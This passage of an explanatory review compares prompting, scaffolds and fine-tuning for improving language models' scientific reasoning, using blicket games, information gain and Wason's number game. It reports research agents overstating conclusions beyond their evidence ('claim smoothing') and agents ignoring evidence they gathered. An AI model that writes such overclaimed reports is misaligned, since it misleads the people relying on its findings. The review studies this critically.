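# Making language models reason more scientifically: prompting and inference-time procedures compared with fine-tuning

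## Scientific reasoning in a language model, and two ways to improve it

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these models to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which run a model in a loop with tools so that it can search a database, run code or plan an experiment and act on the result. Research groups now use agents for scientific work, so it matters how well the underlying models handle evidence. Tests borrowed from psychology, along with simulated laboratories, have revealed several recurring errors. Models show confirmation bias, a tendency to seek evidence that fits the current hypothesis rather than evidence that could refute it. They also show disjunctive bias, a preference for explanations in which any one cause is enough over those in which several causes must act together. They follow misleading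 hints, and they often don't change their conclusions after a result that should have changed them.

Developers can try to correct such errors by changing how they use a model or by changing the model itself. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *BED-LLM* and choose the first approach, because an agent learning a stranger's preferences has no data about that stranger to train on beforehand, and because a method applied at the time of use works with any existing model. They regard improvements to the model itself as complementary.

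### What counts as scientific reasoning

In these experiments, a model reasons scientifically to the extent that it holds several hypotheses at once, chooses tests whose results would separate them, revises its beliefs when a result comes in, and claims no more than the evidence supports. The definition does not include originality. This ideal is older than language models. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned in 1897 that researchers grow fond of an explanation as soon as it seems satisfactory, and the biophysicist John R. Platt later coined the name "strong inference" for inquiry that starts from several rival hypotheses.

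Research groups divide the process in slightly different ways. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, label each step in an agent's record as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, grade agents on updating beliefs, telling hypotheses apart, designing an experiment that exposes the difference, and predicting the result each hypothesis implies. Both schemes concentrate on the course of the inquiry, so the wording of the final conclusion needs a separate check.

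*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) supplies one for agents that read many documents and write a report. It calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. The pipeline extracts the main conclusions from a report, then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each one and, separately, for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one set of research questions, 27% of the claims from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, which the paper classes as materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Language models do the scoring at every stage, so the exact percentages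 deserve some caution, but the gaps between systems are large. Most reasoning games reveal almost none of this overclaiming, because they end with a guess and give the model no way to answer "probably, under these conditions".

### Beliefs, bits and informative tests

An agent that holds several hypotheses needs some way to record how likely each one is. The *prior* is the set of probabilities before a piece of evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is the set afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis h, a test x and a result y,

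p(h | y, x) = p(y | h, x) · p(h) / Σ p(y | h′, x) · p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. Each hypothesis keeps its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it gave to the result that occurred, and the division makes the total come to 1. If every hypothesis predicts results with certainty, the rule reduces to elimination: a hypothesis that predicted wrongly drops to zero, and the survivors share the probability in their old proportions.

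*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

The formula gives log₂ N bits for N equally likely hypotheses, so 16 hypotheses have 4 bits of uncertainty. Suppose eight of them predict "yes" for some test and eight predict "no". Either result leaves eight hypotheses, which have 3 bits, so the test removes 1 bit. Four such tests in a row identify the true hypothesis.

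A lopsided test does worse on average, though it can do better by luck. Suppose that 15 of the 16 hypotheses predict "yes". A "no" would settle the matter at once and remove all 4 bits, but its chance is only 1 in 16. A "yes" removes just 0.09 bits. The average over both results is 0.34 bits, and this average is the *expected information gain* (EIG) of the test:

EIG(x) = H(prior) − Σ p(y | x) · H(posterior after y)

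with the sum over the possible results y. The measure goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who built on Claude Shannon's definition of entropy.

The blicket test, a game from developmental psychology, illustrates the calculation. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a text game for language models. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", which switch on a machine. Under an OR rule, any one blicket on the machine is enough. Under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it together. Three objects allow eight possible sets of blickets, including the empty set, and the two rules double that to 16 hypotheses. Starting with all three objects on the machine yields only 0.34 bits on average, because every hypothesis except the OR rule with no blickets predicts that the machine will switch on. Starting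 with a single object yields 0.95 bits, because six hypotheses predict that the machine will switch on and ten predict that it won't. No opening test in the three-object game yields a full bit.

People and instruments give noisier answers than this machine, so an even split is not enough to make a question informative. This follows from an equivalent formula for EIG, which is the entropy of the result minus the average entropy the result would still have if the true hypothesis were known. Choudhury and colleagues give illustrative numbers for a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the person's identity is known, for a gain of 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but knowing who the person is hardly helps predict it, so 0.88 remains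 and the gain is 0.01.

EIG depends on the list of hypotheses used to calculate it. If the list omits the true explanation, a test can score a full bit without bringing the investigator any closer to it. The usual calculation also considers only the next step, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues describe their EIG-maximising agent as only an approximate upper bound on good exploration.

### Weights and input

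Training sets a model's *weights*, often many billions of numbers, which stay fixed while people use the model. The weights and the input text determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The output therefore depends on the weights, the input and chance.

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) expresses the two kinds of intervention in symbols. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model, changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. Inference means running the model, and an *inference-time procedure* T is anything done during use that changes the output without changing the weights. It changes the distribution of outputs y for an input x from p(y | x) to p(y | x, T).

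Some cases are hard to classify as either prompting or training. In *thinking mode*, a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Models gain this ability through training, but in some, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 series, the user can switch it on and off without changing the weights. Comparisons between prompting and training therefore need to state whether thinking mode was on. *Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (2026) describes a more unusual method, which reroutes the model's internal attention during use without changing the weights or the prompt.

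Some systems also update their weights while in use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes methods that build a small training objective from a single query and fine-tune on it before answering, and argues that the division between training and inference is becoming a continuum. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes improvements that come from a lasting change in the system's state from those that come from extra computation. It counts stored prompts and external memory as state, so its division differs from one based on whether the weights change. Under the latter, training during use is still fine-tuning.

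### Procedures that leave the weights fixed

*Prompting* means changing the text the model receives, and its simplest form is an instruction. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in a game where the model must discover a hidden rule about three numbers. They instructed the model to pick one property of the last triple it tested and build a new triple with the opposite property.

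A prompt can also contain worked examples. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show the model a stereotyped statement together with a response that identifies the stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it with something better founded. The model then responds to a new statement in the same way.

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so in repeated sampling the user runs the prompt many times and takes, for instance, the most common answer. In self-revision, the model revises its own answer. Raj and colleagues let it answer freely and then have it apply the recognise, reflect and replace steps to what it wrote. Because revision uses extra tokens, self-revision should be compared with repeated sampling that uses the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made that comparison for two well-known revision methods, Self-Refine and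 Reflexion, and both did worse than repeated sampling. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may revise better.

The last kind of procedure works through the *scaffold*, the program around every agent's model that formats its prompts, passes on tool results and decides what happens next. A basic scaffold is a loop that adds each tool result to the conversation and calls the model again until a stopping condition holds. More ambitious scaffolds impose a method. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that drives the agent through a full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and belief. An agent with a planner but without the protocol cycled through hypotheses, tests and evidence, but never wrote down a belief and then updated it. A scaffold can also keep the list of hypotheses itself. In GX-Chen and colleagues'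 proposed procedure, the model writes each hypothesis as a short Python function, and ordinary code runs the function on every past observation and removes the hypothesis if the function gets one wrong.

### Training that changes the weights

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more probable. It can be done on a small scale. Raj and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B for 90 update steps on 500 step-by-step responses and 100 general instructions. The responses were of the same kind that they had used as worked examples.

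In fine-tuning, the choice of target outputs can matter more than their quantity. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two kinds of training data for a flight recommendation task. Models trained to copy the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner came close to Bayesian behaviour, while models trained on the true answers fell short of it, even though the ideal reasoner, working from a few observations, is sometimes wrong.

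*Distillation* is fine-tuning a model on outputs from another model, or from the same model under a better prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues used the same model. They ran it with their instruction about opposites, saved the tests it proposed along with its reasoning, and then trained it to produce those tests without the instruction. The training set contained 72,000 proposed tests. If this distillation works perfectly, the model afterwards behaves as if the instruction were always there.

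*Reinforcement learning* does without wanted outputs. The model produces its own, a formula or a judge assigns each one a reward, and training makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way to judge biological hypotheses. The model reads some experimental results and states a probability p that the hypothesis is true. Its reward is

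1 − (p − θ)²

where θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A stated probability of 0.9 earns 0.99 when the hypothesis is true and 0.19 when it is false. If hypotheses of a certain kind are true with frequency q, the average reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(q − p), so it peaks exactly at p = q. Exaggerated confidence costs reward, and so does timidity.

Developers can also reward a model for its choice of tests. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of each question a model asks and include it in the reward. They describe a trade-off between inference-time methods and fine-tuning. Inference-time methods tend to require a lot of computation at every use, and developers must tailor them to a task. A fine-tuned model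 answers quickly but may have learned little beyond its training task. It is therefore important to consider *transfer*, which is improvement on a task other than the one a method was designed or trained for.

### The model's reasoning and the program's

The label "inference-time" covers both instructions meant to improve the model's own reasoning and programs that do part of the reasoning for it, such as eliminating hypotheses or calculating information gain. The table shows how the work is divided in four of the methods above.

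| Method | Proposes hypotheses | Discards refuted ones | Chooses the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to test opposites (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Model | Model | Model |
| Hypothesis sampling (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Model, as Python functions | Program | Model, with the surviving hypotheses in its prompt |
| BED-LLM (Choudhury and colleagues) | Model | Program, using the model's own probabilities for each answer | Program, from questions that the model drafted |
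| Training on information gain (Hartmann and colleagues) | Model | Model | Model, with changed weights |

How the work is divided between the language model and outside code matters little to someone who only wants the right answer. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) argues that it is good design for the language model to supply ideas freely while probabilistic reasoning outside the model dampens its unpredictability and picks the experiments. It seems sensible to leave the bookkeeping to code, which does not lose observations.

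But a good score for the combined system is weak evidence that the model has become better at reasoning. Someone has to put the hypotheses into a form that code can check. In the blicket game, the prompt that asks for hypotheses also tells the model to consider rules in which either one blicket or all of them must be on the machine. The designers thus named the AND rule, which models tend to neglect, before the model had proposed anything. This help is legitimate, but nobody could give it in an investigation where the overlooked kind of cause is unknown. An informative control would instruct the model to list hypotheses and cross them off in its own text, with no code to check the work.

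### Outcome scores and process scores

An *outcome score* records whether the final answer is right, while a *process score* records how the model reached it. Question-answering benchmarks usually record only the outcome score. Process scores are easiest to obtain from *exploration tasks*, in which a model must choose its own tests or actions to find something out, because the environment can log every choice.

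A model can score well on a task without reasoning scientifically. One that always assumes the OR rule will do well in a blicket game where that rule holds, even if it never tests the alternative. Ríos-García and colleagues found something similar in simulated laboratory work. On tasks with a known sequence of steps, agents failed in 82% of runs to use evidence they had gathered, yet the best agents came close to the maximum score on some of those tasks. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, but no newer models.

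GX-Chen and colleagues use both kinds of score. Their outcome score is the share of games in which the model classifies every object correctly. Their process score is based on the number of hypotheses not yet ruled out after each action. If there are N hypotheses at the start and n remain, progress is (N − n) / (N − 1), which reaches 1 when a single hypothesis remains. They compare the model's progress with that of two artificial players, one that acts at random and one that always takes the action with the highest EIG.

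The models' progress needs to be compared with the random player's. In games with eight objects and an AND rule, GPT-4o had made average progress of 0.92 by the end, but random actions reached 0.88. On a scale where random play counts as 0 and complete elimination as 1, GPT-4o scored 0.38, with wide variation between games. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better than random. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Jhaveri and colleagues later gave a version of the game to newer open models, including Qwen3, but scored the process by the ratio of tests that contradict the model's current guess to tests that fit it.

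Counts like these come straight from the log, but other process scores depend on a judge reading the model's written reasoning and need more careful interpretation. Kuroki and colleagues had agents identify which of 20 chemical mechanisms governed a simulated reaction, using up to five experiments, while two language models graded their written reasoning. They then gave nine models a prompt that spelled out the four graded steps. Grades for predictive reasoning rose in all nine, but changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The study included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so the problem is not limited to older systems. The judges saw the reasoning but not how informative the chosen experiment proved to be, and a prompt that asks for explicit predictions will make models write them. Higher grades for written reasoning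 are therefore not enough to show that an intervention improves the inquiry.

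## The blicket test: sampling hypotheses and eliminating them

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. "Blicket" is a made-up word, so a child has to work out which objects are blickets from how the machine behaves. GX-Chen and colleagues chose the test for language models partly because a program can calculate a near-optimal strategy and measure how far a model falls short of it. The models did badly on AND rules, and the team proposed an inference-time procedure that removed the performance gap between AND and OR rules in their eight-object game. In that game, the procedure had help that would not be available in most investigations, and some newer models solve the plain game without the procedure.

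### The game and its players

The room contains four or eight objects, and before each game the program randomly picks two of them to be blickets. With each action, the model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, then reads whether the light is on. It has up to 32 actions and may stop earlier. In the quiz that follows, the model sees the whole record again and answers whether each object is a blicket, and it fails the game if any answer is wrong.

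The two artificial players again serve as points of comparison. The random player also guesses in the quiz. The other, here called the ideal explorer, chooses actions that maximise expected information gain, starting with 32 hypotheses for four objects and 512 for eight. It solved every game. With eight objects, it needed an average of 12.7 actions under AND rules and 14.6 under OR rules, so AND rules are no harder to find for a player that treats the two kinds of rule alike.

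The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and smaller open models from the QwQ and Gemma 3 families. They tried three system messages (standing instructions given at the start of the game). The first explained the game in everyday language. The second added that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, a wording that had nudged human participants towards AND rules in earlier experiments. The third defined a blicket mathematically, as an object whose state carries information about the machine's state. None of the messages mentioned AND or OR.

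The models without built-in reasoning also played the game under four prompt styles. In the simplest, the model was told to reply with only a command. In the others, it was told to plan briefly before acting (ReAct), criticise its own plan (Reflexion) or write out every intermediate step (chain of thought).

### Worse on AND rules, even with good evidence

Accuracy was lower under AND rules than under OR rules across model families, sizes, system messages and prompt styles, and it was lowest in AND games with eight objects. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also ruled out fewer hypotheses while exploring under AND rules. GX-Chen and colleagues report progress scores, which convert to the average number of hypotheses left at the end of exploration. In eight-object games, which start with 512 hypotheses, GPT-4o had one or two left under OR rules but about 40 under AND rules. Random play left about 30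 and 64, so AND games are somewhat harder in themselves, but not by enough to explain GPT-4o's gap. DeepSeek-V3 had a smaller gap, with about 13 and 34 left. GPT-4o-mini had about 100 left under both rules, worse than random play.

To test whether the models failed because they gathered poor evidence or because they misread it, the team gave every model the same ready-made exploration records. These came from GPT-4o, the ideal explorer, random play, and a player that favoured objects it had rarely moved. Under AND rules, every model did better with the ideal explorer's record than with GPT-4o's, so poor exploration accounts for some of the failures. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to perfect accuracy. The ideal explorer's record rules out all but one hypothesis, so the other models were drawing wrong conclusions from sufficient evidence. GPT-4o still did worse on AND rules than on OR rules.

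R1's result is curious because its own exploration under AND rules had been no better than random. Its long reasoning seems to have helped it interpret evidence but not collect it. Experiments with OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which let the user set the amount of reasoning, are consistent with this explanation. Under AND rules, the models eliminated hypotheses more slowly at higher reasoning settings than at lower ones. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that these models may have overfitted to the tasks they trained on, or that extra reasoning amplifies an existing preference for OR rules, but they did not test either idea.

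### An example with three objects

The earlier count for a game with three objects gave 16 hypotheses. Two of these have no blickets, and three more are redundant because a single blicket behaves the same under the OR and AND rules. That leaves 11 hypotheses that differ in behaviour: three with a single blicket, four OR rules with two or three blickets, and four AND rules with two or three.

Suppose the model tries object 0 alone and then object 1 alone, and the light stays off both times. These tests rule out every OR rule that includes either object. A learner who considers only OR rules concludes that object 2 is the blicket, but an unbiased learner still has five possible rules. Object 2 may work alone, or the machine may need 0 and 1 together, 0 and 2, 1 and 2, or all three.

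The two learners should also make different next moves. The OR learner might put all three objects on the machine, see the light come on and take this as confirmation. All five open rules predict that result, so the test yields 0 bits. Testing object 2 alone is better, since it separates one rule from the other four and yields 0.72 bits on average. Testing object 2 together with object 0 separates two rules from three and yields 0.97 bits on average, the most any test can yield. If the light comes on, removing object 0 identifies the rule. If it stays off, two more tests are enough.

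DeepSeek-R1 made a mistake of this kind in an eight-object game where objects 5 and 7 were the blickets under an AND rule. Objects 1 to 7 were added to the machine one after another. The light came on when object 7 was added, went off when it was removed, and came on again when it was put back. R1 concluded that object 7 was the only blicket and that one blicket was enough to turn on the light, although its summary of the evidence included no test of object 7 alone. GPT-4o failed a different game after wrongly stating that object 2 had lit the machine alone, which led it to an OR rule.

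### The remedy

GX-Chen and colleagues interpret the disjunctive bias as a skewed prior. If a model generates OR rules much more readily than AND rules, its tests and conclusions will reflect that. The researchers replace this hidden prior with an explicit list of hypotheses.

1. The program shows the model the observations so far and asks for a set number of hypotheses, each as a short Python function that predicts the light from the positions of the objects. The prompt also shows the hypotheses already on the list and those already eliminated, and asks for different ones.
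2. The program discards functions that don't run, along with duplicates. The rest count equally.
3. The program runs each function on every past observation and eliminates any that gets one wrong.
4. The model sees the surviving hypotheses and chooses an action that should disprove as many as possible.
5. The program records the result and returns to step 3. If no hypothesis survives, it returns to step 1.

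For the quiz, the model sees both the surviving and the eliminated hypotheses.

The flattening comes from step 2. The program discards repeated rules, so how often the model proposes a rule doesn't affect its weight. If a model playing the three-object game proposed one of the four AND rules only once in 20 attempts, those rules would together have a prior probability of 5%, or 1.25% each. Once all 11 rules were on the list with equal weight, each would have about 9%, and the four AND rules together would have 36%. Each new rule also raises the entropy of the list, which leaves more uncertainty for the tests to resolve.

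In the eight-object game, agents that started with more unique hypotheses eliminated possibilities faster and answered the quiz more accurately, and their disadvantage under AND rules disappeared. Without the procedure, GPT-4o tried more combinations and took more steps under AND rules than under OR rules, but the procedure significantly reduced this difference.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested a related system. GPT-4 Turbo proposed rules in plain English and suggested experiments, while a program gave each rule a probability and picked the most informative experiment. In a blicket-like task with eight objects and seven experiments, this system fully solved 7 of 20 problems, while the model playing directly solved none. GPT-4 Turbo was good at proposing and revising rules, but the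 experiments it suggested did not consistently beat random ones. GX-Chen and colleagues let the model choose the experiments, so their success suggests that a written list of rival hypotheses makes that choice easier.

### What the remedy needs

A flat prior over a list of hypotheses gives equal probability to each one listed and none to any other. In the illustration above, the probability of an AND rule that the model fails to propose drops from 1.25% to zero. The procedure can recover only if later tests refute every hypothesis on the list, because only then does it sample more. If a wrong hypothesis survives until the model stops exploring, the procedure never considers the correct one that was left off the list.

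If a model proposes a given rule with probability ε on each draw, and the draws are independent, it misses that rule in all N draws with probability (1 − ε)^N. When ε is 1.25%, this probability is 78% for 20 draws and 37% for 80. The prompt in step 1 asks for hypotheses that are not yet on the list, so it should do better than independent draws, but the model may still miss unlikely rules.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of a problem's valid answers a model can find. It listed all the valid answers by computer, then asked the model for that many proposals. On puzzles about causal graphs with 160 valid answers, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 fitted the observations, but the models found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the valid graphs respectively, because the rest of their proposals were repeats. On the hardest logical expressions, which combine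 two inputs with operators such as AND and OR, GPT-5 found 48% of the valid answers and GPT-4o found 14%.

More samples did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts on those expressions, Claude Opus 4 gained about two percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost ten. The omissions were also systematic. In one comparison, none of seven models found a single valid expression with more than three operators. Asking for expressions of each length in turn raised Grok-4 from 0% to 17% on these long expressions, but GPT-5's overall coverage fell from 38.5% to 30.8%. A model that misses one kind of hypothesis may therefore keep missing it unless the prompt asks for that kind.

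In the blicket game, the sampling prompt named both kinds of rule, a hint that the system messages in the ordinary games don't give. The two conditions therefore differ in both the hint and the list of hypotheses. A fair control would add the hint to the ordinary game without the list. This experiment would be easy to run, and until someone runs it, we won't know whether part of the improvement comes from the hint.

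With eight objects, the game also has only 502 rules that differ in behaviour, few enough for a computer to list, and the machine never errs. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on noisy data. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received noisy measurements of four to seven variables, could fix one variable at a time to see what changed, and had to draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The score (F1) combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 22.9%, while random graphs scored 23.6% and a standard statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. Sonnet had scored 36.1% without any interventions, so experimenting did not help it. Nobody has tried the sampling procedure on this task, and its elimination step would need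 rewriting because a single noisy result can't refute a hypothesis outright.

### The missing comparison with training

GX-Chen and colleagues describe flattening a model's prior through weight updates as "highly non-trivial", and they ran no fine-tuning experiment. Their result shows that an inference-time procedure can work here, but not that fine-tuning would have done worse.

The closest older evidence on training is discouraging, but it comes from small networks trained from scratch. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, used reinforcement learning to train such networks on a blicket game for up to three million steps. Networks with memory learned the rules in their training set but did poorly on rules held out of it. The networks could soon tell an AND machine from an OR machine but could not identify the blickets,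 which suggests that they had memorised particular cases. Kosoy and colleagues caution that the game has only a handful of rules, which may be too few to learn from. A pretrained language model begins with far more knowledge, so these failures are weak evidence about fine-tuning one.

A direct test would be to record the hypothesis-sampling agent's actions, fine-tune the same model to take those actions without the list of hypotheses, and then change the number of objects or the kind of rule. Jhaveri and colleagues came close to this by giving a 45-turn blicket game to models fine-tuned on number rules.

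### Scaffolds that widen the list

The sampling procedure searches only within the kinds of rule named in its prompt. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (April 2026) tried to build a scaffold that detects when those kinds are not enough. All four authors are affiliated with Amigo AI, which sells AI agents for healthcare. *Deep Dive* (Khokhar, 2025) presents one half of the scaffold, the context graph, as the company's proprietary architecture, and *Why Most Healthcare AI Can't Handle Real Patient Conversations* (Uhm, 2025) promotes the other half, dynamic behaviours. The four authors therefore have a commercial interest in the result.

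A *context graph* is a staged plan in the prompt. The agent tests single objects, then combinations, then weighs its hypotheses and finally verifies one. The program allows only certain moves between stages. *Dynamic behaviours* are four monitors. One detects a lack of progress, and the other three detect signs that the order of placement matters, that the machine works only some of the time, or that the rule has changed. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the latest messages and scores from 0 to 10 how well they fit a description such as "a rule that worked has stopped working". If the score is 6 or higher, the program adds a new stage to the plan and notifies the agent.

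The main series had 1,085 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the agents, including the bare model, solved every ordinary AND and OR game. These results differ sharply from those of 2025, but the causes are hard to separate because the model was newer, the games had three or five objects and budgets of 50 or 75 actions, and the task description defined both rules for every agent. Still, the bare model's perfect score shows that a recent model that knows the options may not need a list.

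In the central experiment, the rule changed without warning after a set number of successful activations. In the hardest version, it changed from an AND rule with two of the five objects to an AND rule with the other three. Each agent played 50 games of this version. Some agents triggered the change with their last successful test and answered before they could see its effect, so those answers were bound to be wrong.

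| Agent | Correct, all games | Correct, games with evidence of the change | Answered too early to see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 35 of 50 | 22 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| With the plan | 34 of 50 | 31 of 33 | 14 of 50 |
| With the plan and monitors | 45 of 50 | 41 of 43 | 3 of 50 |

The plan helped agents that had seen the change find the new rule, but it also led more of them to stop slightly too early, which the monitors corrected. With both, the full scaffold got 10 more games right out of 50 than the bare model. When the new rule was easy, the scaffold made almost no difference, getting 98 of 110 games right compared with the bare model's 96.

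Alderete and colleagues emphasize the middle column of results, where they credit the plan with 94% of the improvement. That measure is somewhat suspect because they adopted it only after they saw the early answers in the fourth run, and because it uses a different set of games for each agent. They also present the plan as a cure for disjunctive bias, but the bare model's errors in that column look more like the result of an unfinished search than a preference for OR rules, since it named all five objects as blickets in all eight of them.

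The scaffold did not reliably help with other kinds of surprise. When the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, the three agents were correct in 77%, 77% and 73% of games. The monitor for randomness fired in 77% of these games, so the scaffold usually detected the problem, but the added stage did not give the agent a good way to weigh unreliable evidence. In a separate series of 60 games where the order of placement mattered, the bare model was correct in 20% and the full scaffold in 30%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The designers had written a monitor for each of these surprises in advance, so the list of possible rules still came from people, and even a correct hint about the missing kind of cause was not always enough.

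The main series cost about $807, and the full scaffold cost 30–50% more per game than the bare model with the same number of actions. The experiments covered only one family of models, and the developers refined both the game and the scaffold over many runs, so a test by another group would be useful.

### Adults, children and newer models

GX-Chen and colleagues also compared their models with people, using an experiment from developmental psychology. Participants first see a machine that obeys an AND rule, then three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B lights the machine alone, but A and C together do. C might be enough alone, or the machine might need both. Four-year-olds who have seen the AND evidence tend to call A a blicket, applying the AND rule to the new objects. Adults tend not to, and most of the language models answered like the adults. The finding about people is fairly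 robust, as *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes replications with low-income families in Peru and in the Head Start preschool programme in the United States.

Adults and models kept preferring OR rules after seeing evidence for the alternative. The preference is not irrational in itself, since OR rules may well be more common in everyday life. But in these experiments, the adults and models could only watch tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a comparison in which some adults could choose their own. It involved 306 adults and a game with four objects, two of them causal. A third of the adults tested whatever they liked, a third watched the tests of a matched participant, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's.

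Under AND rules, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched. Among those who proposed tests but saw results from other tests, only 12% succeeded. Adults can evidently discover AND rules when they choose the tests themselves, but proposing tests helps little if they don't see the results.

Six language models played the active version, 24 times under each rule. The table counts the games in which a player got both the objects and the rule right.

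| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Most of these models show a clear disjunctive bias, but GPT-5 failed only twice, which is too few failures to show one. GPT-5 also did better than the average adult under AND rules, with 92% against 67%. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it remained below the top human players, but they defined those players as people who had made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 games were six arrangements, each played four times, so they are less informative than 24 different games would be.

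Neither this study nor that of Alderete and colleagues used the hypothesis-sampling procedure, so its value for newer models is unknown. With four objects, GPT-5 has hardly any room to improve, so a useful new test would need more objects, or kinds of rule that the prompt does not name.

### Whether models inherit the bias from people

Because models showed the same disjunctive bias as adults, GX-Chen and colleagues speculated that models learn it from text that adults wrote. If models generally learn human biases in causal reasoning this way, they should show other well-known ones too. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models for two of these biases, using judgements about a collider, a structure in which two independent causes share one effect.

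For example, either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm. If the alarm is ringing and the wind turns out to be strong, an intruder becomes less likely, because the wind already explains the noise. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people usually do too little of it. If nobody knows whether the alarm is ringing, the strength of the wind doesn't change the probability of an intruder. People still tend to let their belief in one cause affect their belief in the other, an error known as a Markov violation.

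When the effect was present, learning about one cause lowered the probability that 48 undergraduates gave to the other by only about 10 percentage points. The drop was typically much larger in the models. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when they should, while a minority made the human error of treating them as dependent. Irrelevant text in the prompt made these Markov violations more common, though still less common than in people.

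This weakens the general claim that models trained on human text take over human causal biases, but it does not contradict the disjunctive bias itself. The prompts in the collider study state that each cause can bring about the effect independently, which is an OR relation, so assuming OR rules everywhere would not hurt a model's performance. Dettki and colleagues also found that most models followed the causal links in the prompt more strictly than people did and allowed less for unmentioned causes. Such a model could do well when told the right kind of rule but overlook that rule otherwise.

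## Wason's number-rule game: prompted counterexamples against trained ones

The best-known laboratory test of confirmation bias is a game with number triples. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by making up other triples. The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The students wrote down their reason for choosing each triple, and Wason told them whether it fitted. They announced a rule only when they felt highly confident, and if it was wrong, they could continue until the 45-minute limit.

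Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the game for language models in April 2026. They first tried instructions that encourage counterexamples, then fine-tuned models on the tests that models proposed when given one of those instructions. In part of the study, a model was trained on its own prompted tests, which allows an unusually direct comparison between prompting and training.

### Confirming and refuting

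One of Wason's students tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, each time with the idea that the numbers go up by two. All three triples fitted the hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order, and she announced her idea as the answer. It was too narrow, and she gave up after 45 minutes. Her tests could not have revealed the mistake, because every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order.

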